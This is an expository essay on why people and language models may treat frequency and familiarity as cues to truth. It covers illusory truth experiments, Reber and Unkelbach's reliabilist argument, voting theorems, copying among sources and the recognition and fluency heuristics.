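# Frequency and familiarity as cues to truth for people and language models

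## What is meant by frequency, familiarity and ecological validity

The illusory truth effect is the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Psychologists first measured it in the 1970s and have mostly treated it as an error, since it raises belief in false statements as well as true ones. Some have defended it. If most of the statements that people meet repeatedly are true, then having met a statement before is a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to believe it. The same defence can be tried for language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text in which one claim may occur many thousands of times and its denial hardly at all. How far the defence succeeds, for people or for models, depends on how often the frequent claims are the true ones in the material they learned from. Psychologists have a measure for this, which they call ecological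 validity. (The phrase has another common sense, an experiment's resemblance to real life, which is not meant here.)

### Repetition and rated truth

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The researchers chose statements from politics, sports, the arts and other fields that sounded plausible but that few college students would know. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) gives two examples: that lithium is the lightest of all metals, which is true, and that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947, which is false (it was founded in 1949). *That's just like,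 your opinion, man* quotes another of the true statements, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too.

Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false. Ratings of the other statements did not change, so the participants had not simply started giving higher ratings with practice. The experiment also gave them no new information about lithium or China, only the same sentences again.

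The effect is moderate in size. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. The rise in a statement's rating from the first encounter to the second was d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49), and the gap between repeated and new statements in the same test was d = 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57), as reported in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). The statistic d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that a random repeated statement gets a higher rating than a random new one about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

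These estimates look more exact than they are. Dechêne and colleagues had no standard deviation to divide by for 23 of their 51 studies, so they used a value pooled from the others. Because of this problem, Henderson and colleagues dropped their plan for a new meta-analysis and catalogued the studies instead. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Ye and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) on a closely related scale. They too had to fill in many missing values, and the estimate varied between 0.35 and 0.44 depending on how they did it. The effect therefore seems real, with a size of roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation, though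 Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

### Frequency, familiarity and fluency

The experiment involves frequency, familiarity and processing fluency, which are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often a claim, a name or a string of words occurs in what a person or model has been exposed to. It is a property of the environment, so one could count it without examining the person or model. Familiarity is the trace that this exposure leaves in the person or model. Processing fluency is a person's feeling of ease when reading, understanding or recalling something.

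In people the three usually go together. People can more readily identify a word shown behind a visual mask if they have recently seen it on a list, and repeated sentences are likewise easier to take in. On the standard account, this ease raises truth ratings. A person might also reason more explicitly ("I have heard this from several people, so it is probably right"), and Reber and Unkelbach accept that some do. But they also describe a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues that is hard to explain in that way. Participants heard some statements in a man's voice and others in a woman's, and the experimenters told them that one of the voices spoke only falsehoods. Later, participants were still more likely to call that speaker's statements true than they were for new statements. Apparently they had forgotten who said what, but still found the repeated statements easier to take in.

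If repetition raises belief by making statements easier to process, then making them easier to process in other ways should also raise belief, even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by varying the colour of print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in highly visible colours (blue or red) and others in moderately visible ones (green, yellow or light blue). Participants called the moderately visible statements true at about the rate of chance and the highly visible ones true significantly more often, although colour is no evidence of where a city is. The effect was small, with a d of about 0.13, so ease of reading, or at least this way of varying it, influences belief much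 less than repetition does.

Rhyme works similarly. An old proverb that rhymes might persuade people because they have heard it before, or because they assume that a saying that has lasted for centuries must have some truth in it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, therefore used proverbs that their participants did not know. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they paired each of 30 rhyming aphorisms with a version that replaced the last word with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". Participants judged the rhyming versions more accurate as descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned them to separate the wording from the meaning.

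People can also have encountered a statement before without rating it any higher. In *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder report an experiment in which some participants judged lists that mixed old and new statements, while others judged lists that were all old or all new. The old statements got higher ratings only in the mixed lists. Participants with all-old lists had the same earlier exposure, which presumably left the same memory trace, but every statement was about equally easy to process, so none stood out. On this view, people notice when a statement is easier or harder to process than they expected or than what came just before.

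People can even mistake ease of reading for past exposure. In a memory experiment that Reber and Unkelbach summarise, participants studied a list of real and invented words, then had to pick out the ones they had seen from a new list. They wrongly claimed to have seen pronounceable invented words such as HENSION more often than real words or awkward strings such as STOFWUS. Real words are easier to read than HENSION, but people expect that ease, so they are less likely to mistake it for past exposure. The feeling of familiarity is therefore an imperfect record of frequency, which is one reason to distinguish the two terms.

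### Cue and criterion

These experiments all show that people use familiarity and ease when they judge truth. Whether they are right to do so is a separate question, usually framed in terms from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wrote about perception in the 1950s. Brunswik started from the idea that people often have to judge things they cannot observe. For example, the eyes receive two flat images and no direct information about depth. People infer depth from signs in the images: near objects hide far ones, seem to move faster when the viewer moves, and have surfaces that look coarser. Brunswik called the thing to be inferred the distal criterion, distal because it lies out in the world, and the observable signs proximal cues.

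Cues differ in how closely they correlate with the criterion. As Unkelbach and Greifeneder explain, overlap is a perfect cue to depth, since an object that hides another is always the closer one. Surface texture is only a probabilistic cue, because things other than distance also affect it. People also differ in how much weight they give a cue, and this weight need not match how well the cue predicts the criterion. For example, some institutions admit students on test scores alone and others ignore the scores, and they cannot both be right about how well the scores predict ability.

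Truth is a distal criterion in the same sense. Nothing in the sentence about lithium shows whether it is true, but a reader can tell whether it seems familiar. (Hasher and colleagues called frequency a "criterion" for truth, meaning a standard that people apply. In Brunswik's vocabulary it is a cue.) The illusory truth effect measures how much weight people give to the cue. It doesn't measure how well the cue indicates truth, because the researcher decides which statements to repeat. If the researcher repeats true and false statements equally often, repetition carries no information about truth in the experiment, though it may outside the laboratory.

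The worth of the cue is its ecological validity. Brunswik expressed this as a correlation between cue and criterion. A simpler definition, convenient when the answer is either right or wrong, is

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right inferences that the cue gives in some environment and W the number of wrong ones.

Suppose a person meets 200 statements, finds 80 of them familiar, and infers that those 80 are true. If 60 of them are, then R = 60, W = 20 and v = 60/80 = 0.75. The 120 unfamiliar statements don't enter the calculation, because the person infers nothing about them. Whether 0.75 is good depends on how well the person could do without the cue. If 66 of the unfamiliar statements are also true, then 126 of the 200 are true, and someone who believed every statement would be right 63% of the time. Familiarity improves on this by 12 percentage points, which is useful but much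 less than 0.75 might suggest. The correlation between familiarity and truth in the same example is only about 0.20, so it matters which of the two numbers a researcher quotes.

Some judgments are comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger. In these, the judge can infer an answer from familiarity only when they know one name and not the other. The accuracy of these inferences should be compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

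A cue's validity depends on the environment and can change when the environment does. Imagine that the same person has spent a month reading a campaign of false rumours, and that only 30 of the 80 familiar statements are now true. The validity of the cue falls to 0.375. The person may feel no difference, since the rumours are just as familiar as the facts were. A defence of trusting familiar statements therefore needs a premise about the environment. Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth, assuming that most of the statements people have encountered are true.

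### Language models

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. Software first divides a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable in that place. The adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5, so it falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that occur in the text. Developers repeat this step over the whole corpus, then usually train the model further to answer questions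 and follow instructions.

A token probability is the probability that a model gives to one token, given the text before it. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney" (the figures are invented). These are probabilities of what text comes next, although the first is often a reasonable approximation of the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. If the preceding paragraph describes a quiz contestant who always gets capitals wrong, a good model should raise the probability of "Sydney", even though the capital is still Canberra. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so long answers tend to have low probabilities whether or not they are true. Comparisons therefore make most sense between answers of similar form to the same question.

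In both people and models, exposure to a statement leaves a trace that need not record whether the statement was true. A training step makes the next token more probable whether the sentence is true or false. Familiarity in a model can therefore mean a raised probability, and researchers can ask how often it points to the right answer, as they do with the human feeling of familiarity. It is somewhat easier to study in models, because researchers can read the probability directly, whereas in people they have to infer the trace from ratings and reaction times.

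The account of pretraining does not require a model to feel ease, or to notice that one sentence was easier to process than the last. The experiments on fluency therefore apply to models to different degrees. A model that takes in only text receives the same tokens whether a sentence was printed in blue or in yellow, so the effect of print colour has no counterpart. Rhyme changes the words themselves and could well change their probabilities, but it would do so through the statistics of the corpus. The result with the mixed lists, which depends on one sentence standing out against its neighbours, gives no particular reason to expect the same pattern in a model.

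Even in people, the feeling of ease may not fully explain why repeated statements seem true. Ye and colleagues describe a newer account, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge the statement true when those links are present and fit together. The theory allows that ease may also play a role, and it has not replaced the older account. But it more closely resembles what happens in pretraining, where repeated text strengthens the association between "capital of Australia" and whichever city usually follows it.

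## Why repeated statements might be true more often than not

Psychologists have disagreed about whether repetition is a reason to believe a statement. Ian Begg and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the truthful and the lying voice, saw "no logical reason for repetition to affect rated truth" (quoted in Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015, *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*). Reber and Unkelbach make the most explicit argument for the other side, combining a philosophical theory of justified belief with a short probability calculation.

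### The argument from reliability

Reber and Unkelbach ask only whether fluency leads to true beliefs, not whether those beliefs have other benefits. A woman at risk of heart disease, for example, may do better if she thinks she is healthy, since worry could raise her blood pressure, but this is no evidence that she is healthy. To judge fluency, Reber and Unkelbach use the reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that a belief is justified when it comes from a mental process that yields a high enough share of true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable.

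Goldman wanted a high threshold. Reber and Unkelbach accept anything better than chance, which is 50% when the choice is between "true" and "false". A process that is right 51% of the time would pass, although few people would want to rely on it for anything important.

The next step is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of an observation. Here the observation is that a statement is fluent:

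p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) / [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

p(true | fluent) is the probability that a statement is true given that it is fluent. Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, so their p(true) is the base rate of truth among those statements.

They then assume that true and false statements become fluent equally easily, so that p(fluent | true) = p(fluent | false), because each exposure should have the same effect on a person who doesn't know whether the statement is true. The two equal terms cancel, leaving p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)], which is p(true). If more than half of the statements a person has met are true, then more than half of the fluent ones are true, and fluency passes the test.

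To estimate how accurate people would be, Reber and Unkelbach also needed to know how often people judge fluent statements true. In a 2009 experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements. They had seen half of the statements 30 minutes earlier, and they called 58.7% of those true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the statements people have met are true. Since the students can't tell true statements from false ones, they call 60% of each kind true. Out of 100 statements, the result is as follows.

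| | Actually true | Actually false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged true | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judged false | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The correct judgments are the 54 and the 4, so accuracy is 58%. More generally, if a is the share of statements that are true and j the share that people judge true,

accuracy = a × j + (1 − a) × (1 − j) = 1/2 + 2 × (a − 1/2) × (j − 1/2)

The second form shows that accuracy is above 50% whenever a and j are both above one half. Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people are justified in using fluency as a cue to truth if most of the statements they have encountered are true.

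### What fluency adds to the base rate

This conclusion follows from the assumptions, but fluency contributes almost nothing to it. If true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent, p(true | fluent) equals p(true). Someone who already knew that 90% of statements were true would learn nothing more about whether a particular statement was true by noticing that it was easy to read. They could get the same expected score of 58% by answering "true" at random 60% of the time. If they answered "true" every time, they would score 90%.

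Reber and Unkelbach accept that an ideally rational person would always follow a valid cue, but reply that real people tend to match probabilities, so if an answer is right 75% of the time, people give it about 75% of the time. But this doesn't really account for the 60%. Someone who matched a base rate of 90% would say "true" 90% of the time and be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

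Of the 42 errors in the table, 36 are true statements that people reject. If 90% of the statements in the environment are true, people in the example believe too little, and the illusory truth effect helps them by making them believe more. However, anything else that made them say "true" more often would help just as much.

In the table, the cue picks out true statements no better than chance, even if we measure accuracy only over the statements people believe. One might argue that this is the right measure because Goldman's theory is about the beliefs that a process produces. Of the 60 statements that people believe, 54 are true. This 90% is the cue's ecological validity as defined earlier, R / (R + W), and it is much higher than the 58% accuracy over all judgments. But it is the same as the base rate, so 60 statements drawn at random from the 100 would also be 90% true on average.

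The argument also doesn't fully justify the illusory truth effect, which is a difference in belief between repeated and new statements. For that difference to be reasonable, repeated statements must be true more often than new ones, not just true most of the time. If 90% of both were true, there would be no reason to rate the new ones lower. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that their analysis doesn't justify disbelief in new statements, because it doesn't cover them.

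An example from one of their reviewers, printed in a footnote, helps separate the two questions. The reviewer considered all possible statements, including those nobody has ever made, and supposed that only one in 1,000 was true. A true statement had a 1/3 chance of being fluent and a false one a 1/1000 chance, presumably because people never encounter most possible false statements. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of about 1/4 that a fluent statement is true. A fluent statement is therefore still more likely to be false than true, but it is about 250 times more likely to be true than a statement whose fluency is unknown.

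The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a statement is true are p(true) / p(false). An observation multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is (1/3) / (1/1000), or about 333, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 1 to 3. In Reber and Unkelbach's own example the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The table also includes the earlier example of a person who encountered 200 statements and found 80 of them familiar.

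| Example | Probability of truth before | Likelihood ratio | Probability of truth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fluency, 90% of statements true | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| The reviewer's example | 0.1% | 333 | 25% |
| 200 statements, 80 of them familiar | 63% | 1.8 | 75% |

In the first row, a fluent statement is more likely true than false, but its fluency does not make it more likely to be true. In the second row, fluency raises the probability that the statement is true, but the statement is still more likely false. Only in the third row does fluency both support belief and improve on the base rate. A defence of the illusory truth effect needs a likelihood ratio above 1, whatever the base rate.

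The ratio could be above 1 because true statements are easier to process, a possibility Reber and Unkelbach mention. A false statement may fit less well with what a person already knows, and they point out that fluency would then be a better cue than they claim. Silva and colleagues cite the finding that people respond faster to true statements than to false ones. But people could respond faster because they already know the answer, in which case they don't need the cue.

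*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba, Reber and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, with 712 participants in total, that separated actual truth from believed truth. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than those they knew to be false, and correct calculations easier to read or listen to than incorrect ones. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, they found true statements no easier. This supports the assumption that true and false statements are equally fluent on a single reading. So if fluency carries information about unfamiliar facts, it must be because people encounter true statements more often.

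### One true answer and many false ones

Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to expect repeated statements to be true more often than not, although it fits poorly with their assumption of equal fluency. Many questions have one true answer and many false ones. Their example is the height of the Cheops pyramid, which they give as 138.75 metres. People who know the height all write that figure, while people who are mistaken might write 123 metres, 124, or almost any other plausible number. Unless one particular error becomes common, the true figure should occur more often than any single false one.

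Suppose 40% of the people who write about a question give the correct answer, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, so that each wrong answer comes from 6% of writers. Most statements about the question are then false, so a reader would not be justified by Reber and Unkelbach's standard in believing the statements they read. But the correct answer is almost seven times as common as any wrong one, so a reader who chose the most common answer would usually be right.

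The gain comes from agreement. Suppose that a reader starts with no idea which of the 11 answers is right and gives each a probability of 1/11, or 9%. After one writer gives an answer, its probability rises to 40%. If a second writer independently gives the same answer, the calculation is

0.40² / (0.40² + 10 × 0.06²) = 0.160 / 0.196 = 82%

If a third writer agrees, the probability that the answer is correct rises to 97%. Each writer who agrees multiplies the odds favouring that answer over any particular rival by 0.40 / 0.06, or about 6.7. Each writer who gives the rival answer divides those odds by the same amount, so the odds depend on how many more writers give one answer than the other.

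A sense of how often one has seen an answer is much more useful than a sense of having seen it before. Suppose that the reader has seen five independent answers to the question. The chance that the true answer is among them is 92%, and the chance for any particular false answer is 27%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. But there are ten false answers, and the reader will have seen two or three of them on average, so an answer seen at least once is only 26% likely to be true. An answer seen at least twice is 68% likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach's calculation treats all repeated statements as equally fluent, however often they occur, so it leaves out frequency, the most informative part of the cue in this example.

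Reber and Unkelbach also argue that true statements must be coherent with one another because they describe the same world. If Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and the Earth is the third planet, then Venus can't be the fourth. A set of statements that contradict each other must therefore include at least one falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments by Topolinski and colleagues in which participants processed sets of three words more easily when the words were related in meaning, even if the participants hadn't noticed the connection. If people find incoherent material harder to process, then difficulty could be a sign of falsehood.

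This argument seems weaker than the one from scattered errors. The words in "Venus is the third planet from the Sun" belong together just as well as those in the true version, so the experiments give little reason to think that people would find the false sentence harder. False statements can also be perfectly consistent with one another.

### Answers as votes

The claim that the truth is repeated most when errors are scattered has a mathematical counterpart in voting theory. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered a jury choosing between two options. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is also more likely to be right than wrong. The probability that it is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

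With two options, each juror has to be right more than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a version for any number of options in which the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. When errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, each voter only has to be right with a probability above 1/k, where k is the total number of options. For the question with 11 answers, that threshold is just over 9%.

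The reason is the law of large numbers. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones. A small group might favour a wrong option, but in a large group the shares will be close to those probabilities, so the correct option will lead.

The group must be larger when voters are only slightly more likely to pick the correct option than a wrong one. In one of List and Goodin's examples, there are five options, and each voter has a 35% chance of picking the correct one and a 20% chance of picking the most popular wrong one. The correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. When there are three options, and each voter has a 34% chance of picking the correct one and a 33% chance of picking each wrong one, the correct option wins outright only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

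A reader who believes the most familiar answer is in effect counting each text as a vote. The comparison is inexact because some people write about a question many times, and people who know they don't know the answer may not write about it at all. Their silence would probably make the most common answer more reliable. The theorem also applies to the total count, but each reader sees only a small sample. Still, it gives a precise condition under which the most common answer tends to be true. The same arithmetic could apply to a language model whose training text contains scattered errors, if training makes the model favour the most common answer.

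The condition can fail even when nobody copies anyone. Suppose that 40% of writers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, 45% name Sydney and the rest name other cities. The writers who name Sydney may each have guessed independently that the capital is the best-known city. A larger sample of writers would then make it more certain that Sydney leads. Questions with only two possible answers are also a problem, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The argument works best for names, dates and quantities, and is weak for yes-or-no questions such as whether coffee raises blood pressure.

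### When writers copy one another

The theorem in List and Goodin also requires voters to be independent, though List and Goodin note that the two-option version still holds under some kinds of dependence. Sources are independent when their errors don't come from copying one another or from a common origin. Much text isn't independent in this sense. Newspapers print the same agency report, websites reuse encyclopedia articles, and people repeat what a friend told them.

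If 100 writers copy their answer from one source without checking it, their 100 statements give the reader no more evidence than one would. In the example with 11 answers, the probability that the answer is true stays at 40%.

Even the possibility of copying weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose two writers agree, and the second copied the first with probability c. The second writer then gives the same answer with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.40 if it is true and c + (1 − c) × 0.06 if it is false. When c is close to 1, these probabilities are almost equal, so the agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is true.

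| Chance that the second writer copied the first | Probability that the shared answer is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 40% |

A 10% chance of copying removes more than a third of what the second writer would otherwise add.

Copies can also outweigh good evidence. Suppose 100 texts answer the question, 30 by independent writers and 70 that all repeat one further source. About 12 of the 30 will give the true answer, and each wrong answer will appear about twice. But the copied source is wrong 60% of the time, and its error then appears in at least 70 texts. The most common answer is therefore right only about 40% of the time, no more often than a single writer. A reader who recognised the copies and counted them once would have 31 independent answers, and the true one would nearly always be the most common.

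Copied claims can still be likely to be true. If everyone copies a source that is right 98% of the time, the claim is 98% likely to be true, however often the reader sees it. Copies can also add evidence if people are less likely to pass on false claims than true ones. Suppose that each person who considers passing on a claim checks it independently, and that these checks stop 20% of false claims and no true ones. Each time someone passes the claim on, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If ten people in a row consider a claim with a 40% chance of being true, and all ten pass it on, its probability rises to about 86%. Two fully independent writers would provide almost as much evidence.

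### How much of what people meet is true

When errors are scattered across many different false statements, frequency can be informative even if most statements are false. But this doesn't help with every question, and copying weakens it, so trusting familiar statements would be much safer if a high proportion of statements were true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* proposes that the illusory truth effect is a rational adaptation to environments where information is generally of high quality, which again assumes that the environment is reliable.

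Laboratory experiments can't show that repeated statements are true more often than not, because researchers choose which statements to repeat. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, add that researchers look for cases where ease misleads, because errors reveal that people were relying on it. For example, Tversky and Kahneman found that people think more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, apparently because words beginning with "r" come to mind more easily. In fact, "r" is more common as the third letter, but this is true of only eight consonants. For most consonants, going by ease would give the right answer.

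Reber and Unkelbach's first positive argument is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quality, which is to say only what one believes to be true. Reber and Unkelbach infer that listeners are entitled to assume that what they hear is true.

This seems reasonable for a stranger giving directions to the station. But the maxim concerns honesty, and honest people can be wrong. They can also share the same mistake if they believe something because they have often heard it. A person who sincerely repeats a familiar rumour makes it more familiar without adding evidence. Reber and Unkelbach also mention marketing and political campaigns, in which people may repeat claims without much concern for the maxim.

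Reber and Unkelbach also cite the accuracy of encyclopedias. A 2005 comparison in *Nature* found relatively few errors in encyclopedia articles, but it counted only errors, so it gives no error rate. A 2010 study of cancer information found that fewer than 2% of statements were inaccurate, both on Wikipedia and in a professional database maintained by the US National Cancer Institute. This suggests that a base rate of true statements far above 90% is possible, but encyclopedias have editors who look for mistakes. Reber and Unkelbach call the evidence preliminary and the set of statements narrow.

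In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) used large panels that recorded television viewing and computer and phone use to measure how Americans divided their time between kinds of media from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, of which at most 14.2% was news. Fake news made up about 1% of news consumption and 0.15% of the total, or roughly 40 seconds a day. But about 2% of the people in the desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news, although most of them read very little online news of any kind.

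This is good evidence that fake-news sites don't dominate what Americans see. If the number of sentences people see is proportional to the time they spend, those sites could lower the overall share of true sentences by only 0.15 percentage points, even if every sentence on them were false. But this isn't evidence that the other 99.85% is true. Allen and colleagues counted time on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or highly partisan news. Apart from YouTube, they classified whole sites and programmes, not individual claims, so a false report from a generally reliable newspaper counts as ordinary news. They did not measure how much ordinary news is false or misleading.

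The researchers think public misinformation is more likely to come from ordinary news, or from people avoiding news altogether, than from outright fakery. One of them, David Rothschild, told Inverse that people who worry about misinformation should look at untruthfulness in the mainstream, because that is where the audience is. About 86% of the time people spent on media went on things other than news, such as drama, sport and games, and it is hard even to define what share of the statements in a drama is true. Viewing time is also a poor guide to the text that language models learn from, which includes pages whether or not anyone reads them.

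A single base rate can also be misleading, however well researchers measure it, because most of what people hear in a day is mundane, such as what time the shop closes or who won the match, and mostly true. The claims people are unsure about are a small and unusual part of the whole. Suppose a person comes across 900 everyday statements, of which 97% are true, and 100 claims about diet and health, of which 40% are true. The overall base rate is 91%. A person who therefore gave a familiar health claim a 91% chance of being true would be badly overconfident. The right figure is 40%, unless there is some further reason to think that true health claims are repeated more than false ones.

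## How well familiarity works for people, and whether they adjust to a misleading environment

Researchers can measure how well familiarity works by asking questions with known answers and counting how often the familiar answer is right. Psychologists have done this mostly for quantities, such as city populations, and hardly at all for the truth of statements. Other experiments test whether people rely less on familiarity when it misleads them. People sometimes do, but how much less depends heavily on what they have learned about the environment and what they can remember when they judge.

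### From the world to the newspaper to the mind

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but only about half recognised the name San Antonio. Those who didn't could use what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the recognition heuristic: if you recognise only one of two things, infer that it has the higher value. Most Americans can't use it because they know both names.

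A dozen people are too few to prove anything, but Goldstein reports in *The recognition heuristic* (2011) that a BBC radio programme later asked its listeners a similar question, whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger. In New York, 65% correctly chose Detroit, compared with 82% in London.

The heuristic works only if people are more likely to have heard of large cities than small ones. Few people have looked up the population of San Antonio, so something they do encounter must link a city's size to whether they recognise its name. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this the mediator, and their main example is the newspaper. Large cities appear in the news more often, and people are more likely to recognise names that appear there often. Researchers can separately measure the link between population (the criterion) and newspaper coverage, and the link between coverage and recognition.

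Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of these cities they had heard of. They did the same for American cities, using the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

| Correlation between | German cities | American cities |
|---|---|---|
| Population and number of articles | 0.70 | 0.72 |
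| Number of articles and share of people who recognise the city | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and share of people who recognise the city | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Recognition correlates more strongly with coverage in the newspaper than with population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose, for example, are large cities that get little coverage abroad, and foreigners' recognition of them is low. If the newspaper were the only link between population and recognition, and the relationships were linear, the correlation in the bottom row would be roughly the product of the two above it, which is 0.55 for German cities and 0.62 for American ones. The measured correlations are slightly higher, as one would expect if people also learn about cities from other newspapers, television, travel and sport.

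Goldstein and Gigerenzer also measured how often the heuristic would give the right answer. They call this the recognition validity, which is the R / (R + W) defined earlier, counted over all pairs in which a person recognises exactly one name. Among 20 residents of Berlin, it averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the highest mountains, 0.69 for the longest rivers and 0.64 for the largest seas. The figure for Indian cities is high for people who may know nothing about India except a few names. However, they offered the topics as examples, not as a random sample of the questions people face, so an average across the topics would not show how well recognition works in general.

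A high validity also doesn't guarantee a high score, because the heuristic is silent when a person recognises both names or neither. Suppose a test consists of all possible pairs from a list of cities. Let a be the share of pairs in which a person recognises exactly one city, b the share in which they recognise neither, and c the share in which they recognise both. They follow recognition when they know one name, guess when they know neither, and use whatever else they know when they recognise both. If r is the recognition validity and q is their accuracy when they recognise both cities, their expected score is

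score = a × r + b × 1/2 + c × q

In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's example, there are 100 cities, r is 0.8 and q is 0.6. Someone who has heard of none of the cities scores 50%, and someone who has heard of all of them scores 60%. For someone who has heard of half, a is about 0.505 and b and c are about 0.247 each, so the score is nearly 68%. This less-is-more effect occurs whenever r is greater than q, if both stay constant as people learn more names. Someone who has heard of all the cities does worse than someone who has heard of half because familiarity no longer separates one city from another. The lists of all-old statements described earlier had the same problem.

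### When both names are familiar

People who recognise two names may recognise one faster than the other. The fluency heuristic is to infer that the name recognised faster has the higher value. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, in *Fluency Heuristic* (2008), tested how often this inference would be right. They showed each of 160 students in Basel some of 474 names, one at a time on a screen, and recorded how long the student took to press a key for "heard of it" or "not heard of it". The names came from five groups, which Hertwig and colleagues call environments: 118 US cities, the 100 German companies with the highest revenue, 106 music artists with the highest US record sales, the 50 best-paid athletes and the 100 richest billionaires.

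Hertwig and colleagues then looked at pairs in which a student had recognised both names, with response times at least 100 milliseconds apart. In 66% of such pairs of cities, the name the student recognised faster belonged to the larger city. The figure was 58% for companies and musicians, and between 58% and 66% for athletes and billionaires. Familiarity therefore did better than chance in all five environments, but not by much. At 58%, a person would get eight more answers right in every hundred than by tossing a coin.

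The five environments were also favourable, because Hertwig and colleagues chose ones where they expected the cue to work. These figures hold only if people can always tell which name they recognised faster. In a second study, students did this correctly about 76% of the time when the recognition times differed by more than 100 milliseconds, but barely better than chance when the difference was smaller. Based on the students' own judgments of which name they recognised faster, the cue's validity was 65% for cities and 58% for companies, but only 52% for musicians.

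Media coverage helps explain the differences between environments. Hertwig and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in a large archive of German print media from 2000 to 2004. Mentions were most closely related to the criterion for cities, which also had the highest validity. The relationship was weak for companies and musicians, and their validities were low.

A difference in speed is also a better cue when it is larger. In a third study, Hertwig and colleagues split the pairs of cities in half by the size of this difference, and the validity was 56% for the smaller differences and 69% for the larger ones. Someone who relied on the feeling only when it was clear would avoid many of the cases where it is little help.

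In all five environments, having heard of only one of the two names was a better cue than having heard of both and recognised one faster. Hertwig and colleagues attribute this to how much the things being compared differ. A city that a student has heard of and one that they haven't will often differ greatly in size. Two cities they have heard of are usually both fairly large, so the difference in size is smaller and recognition speed is a weaker guide to it.

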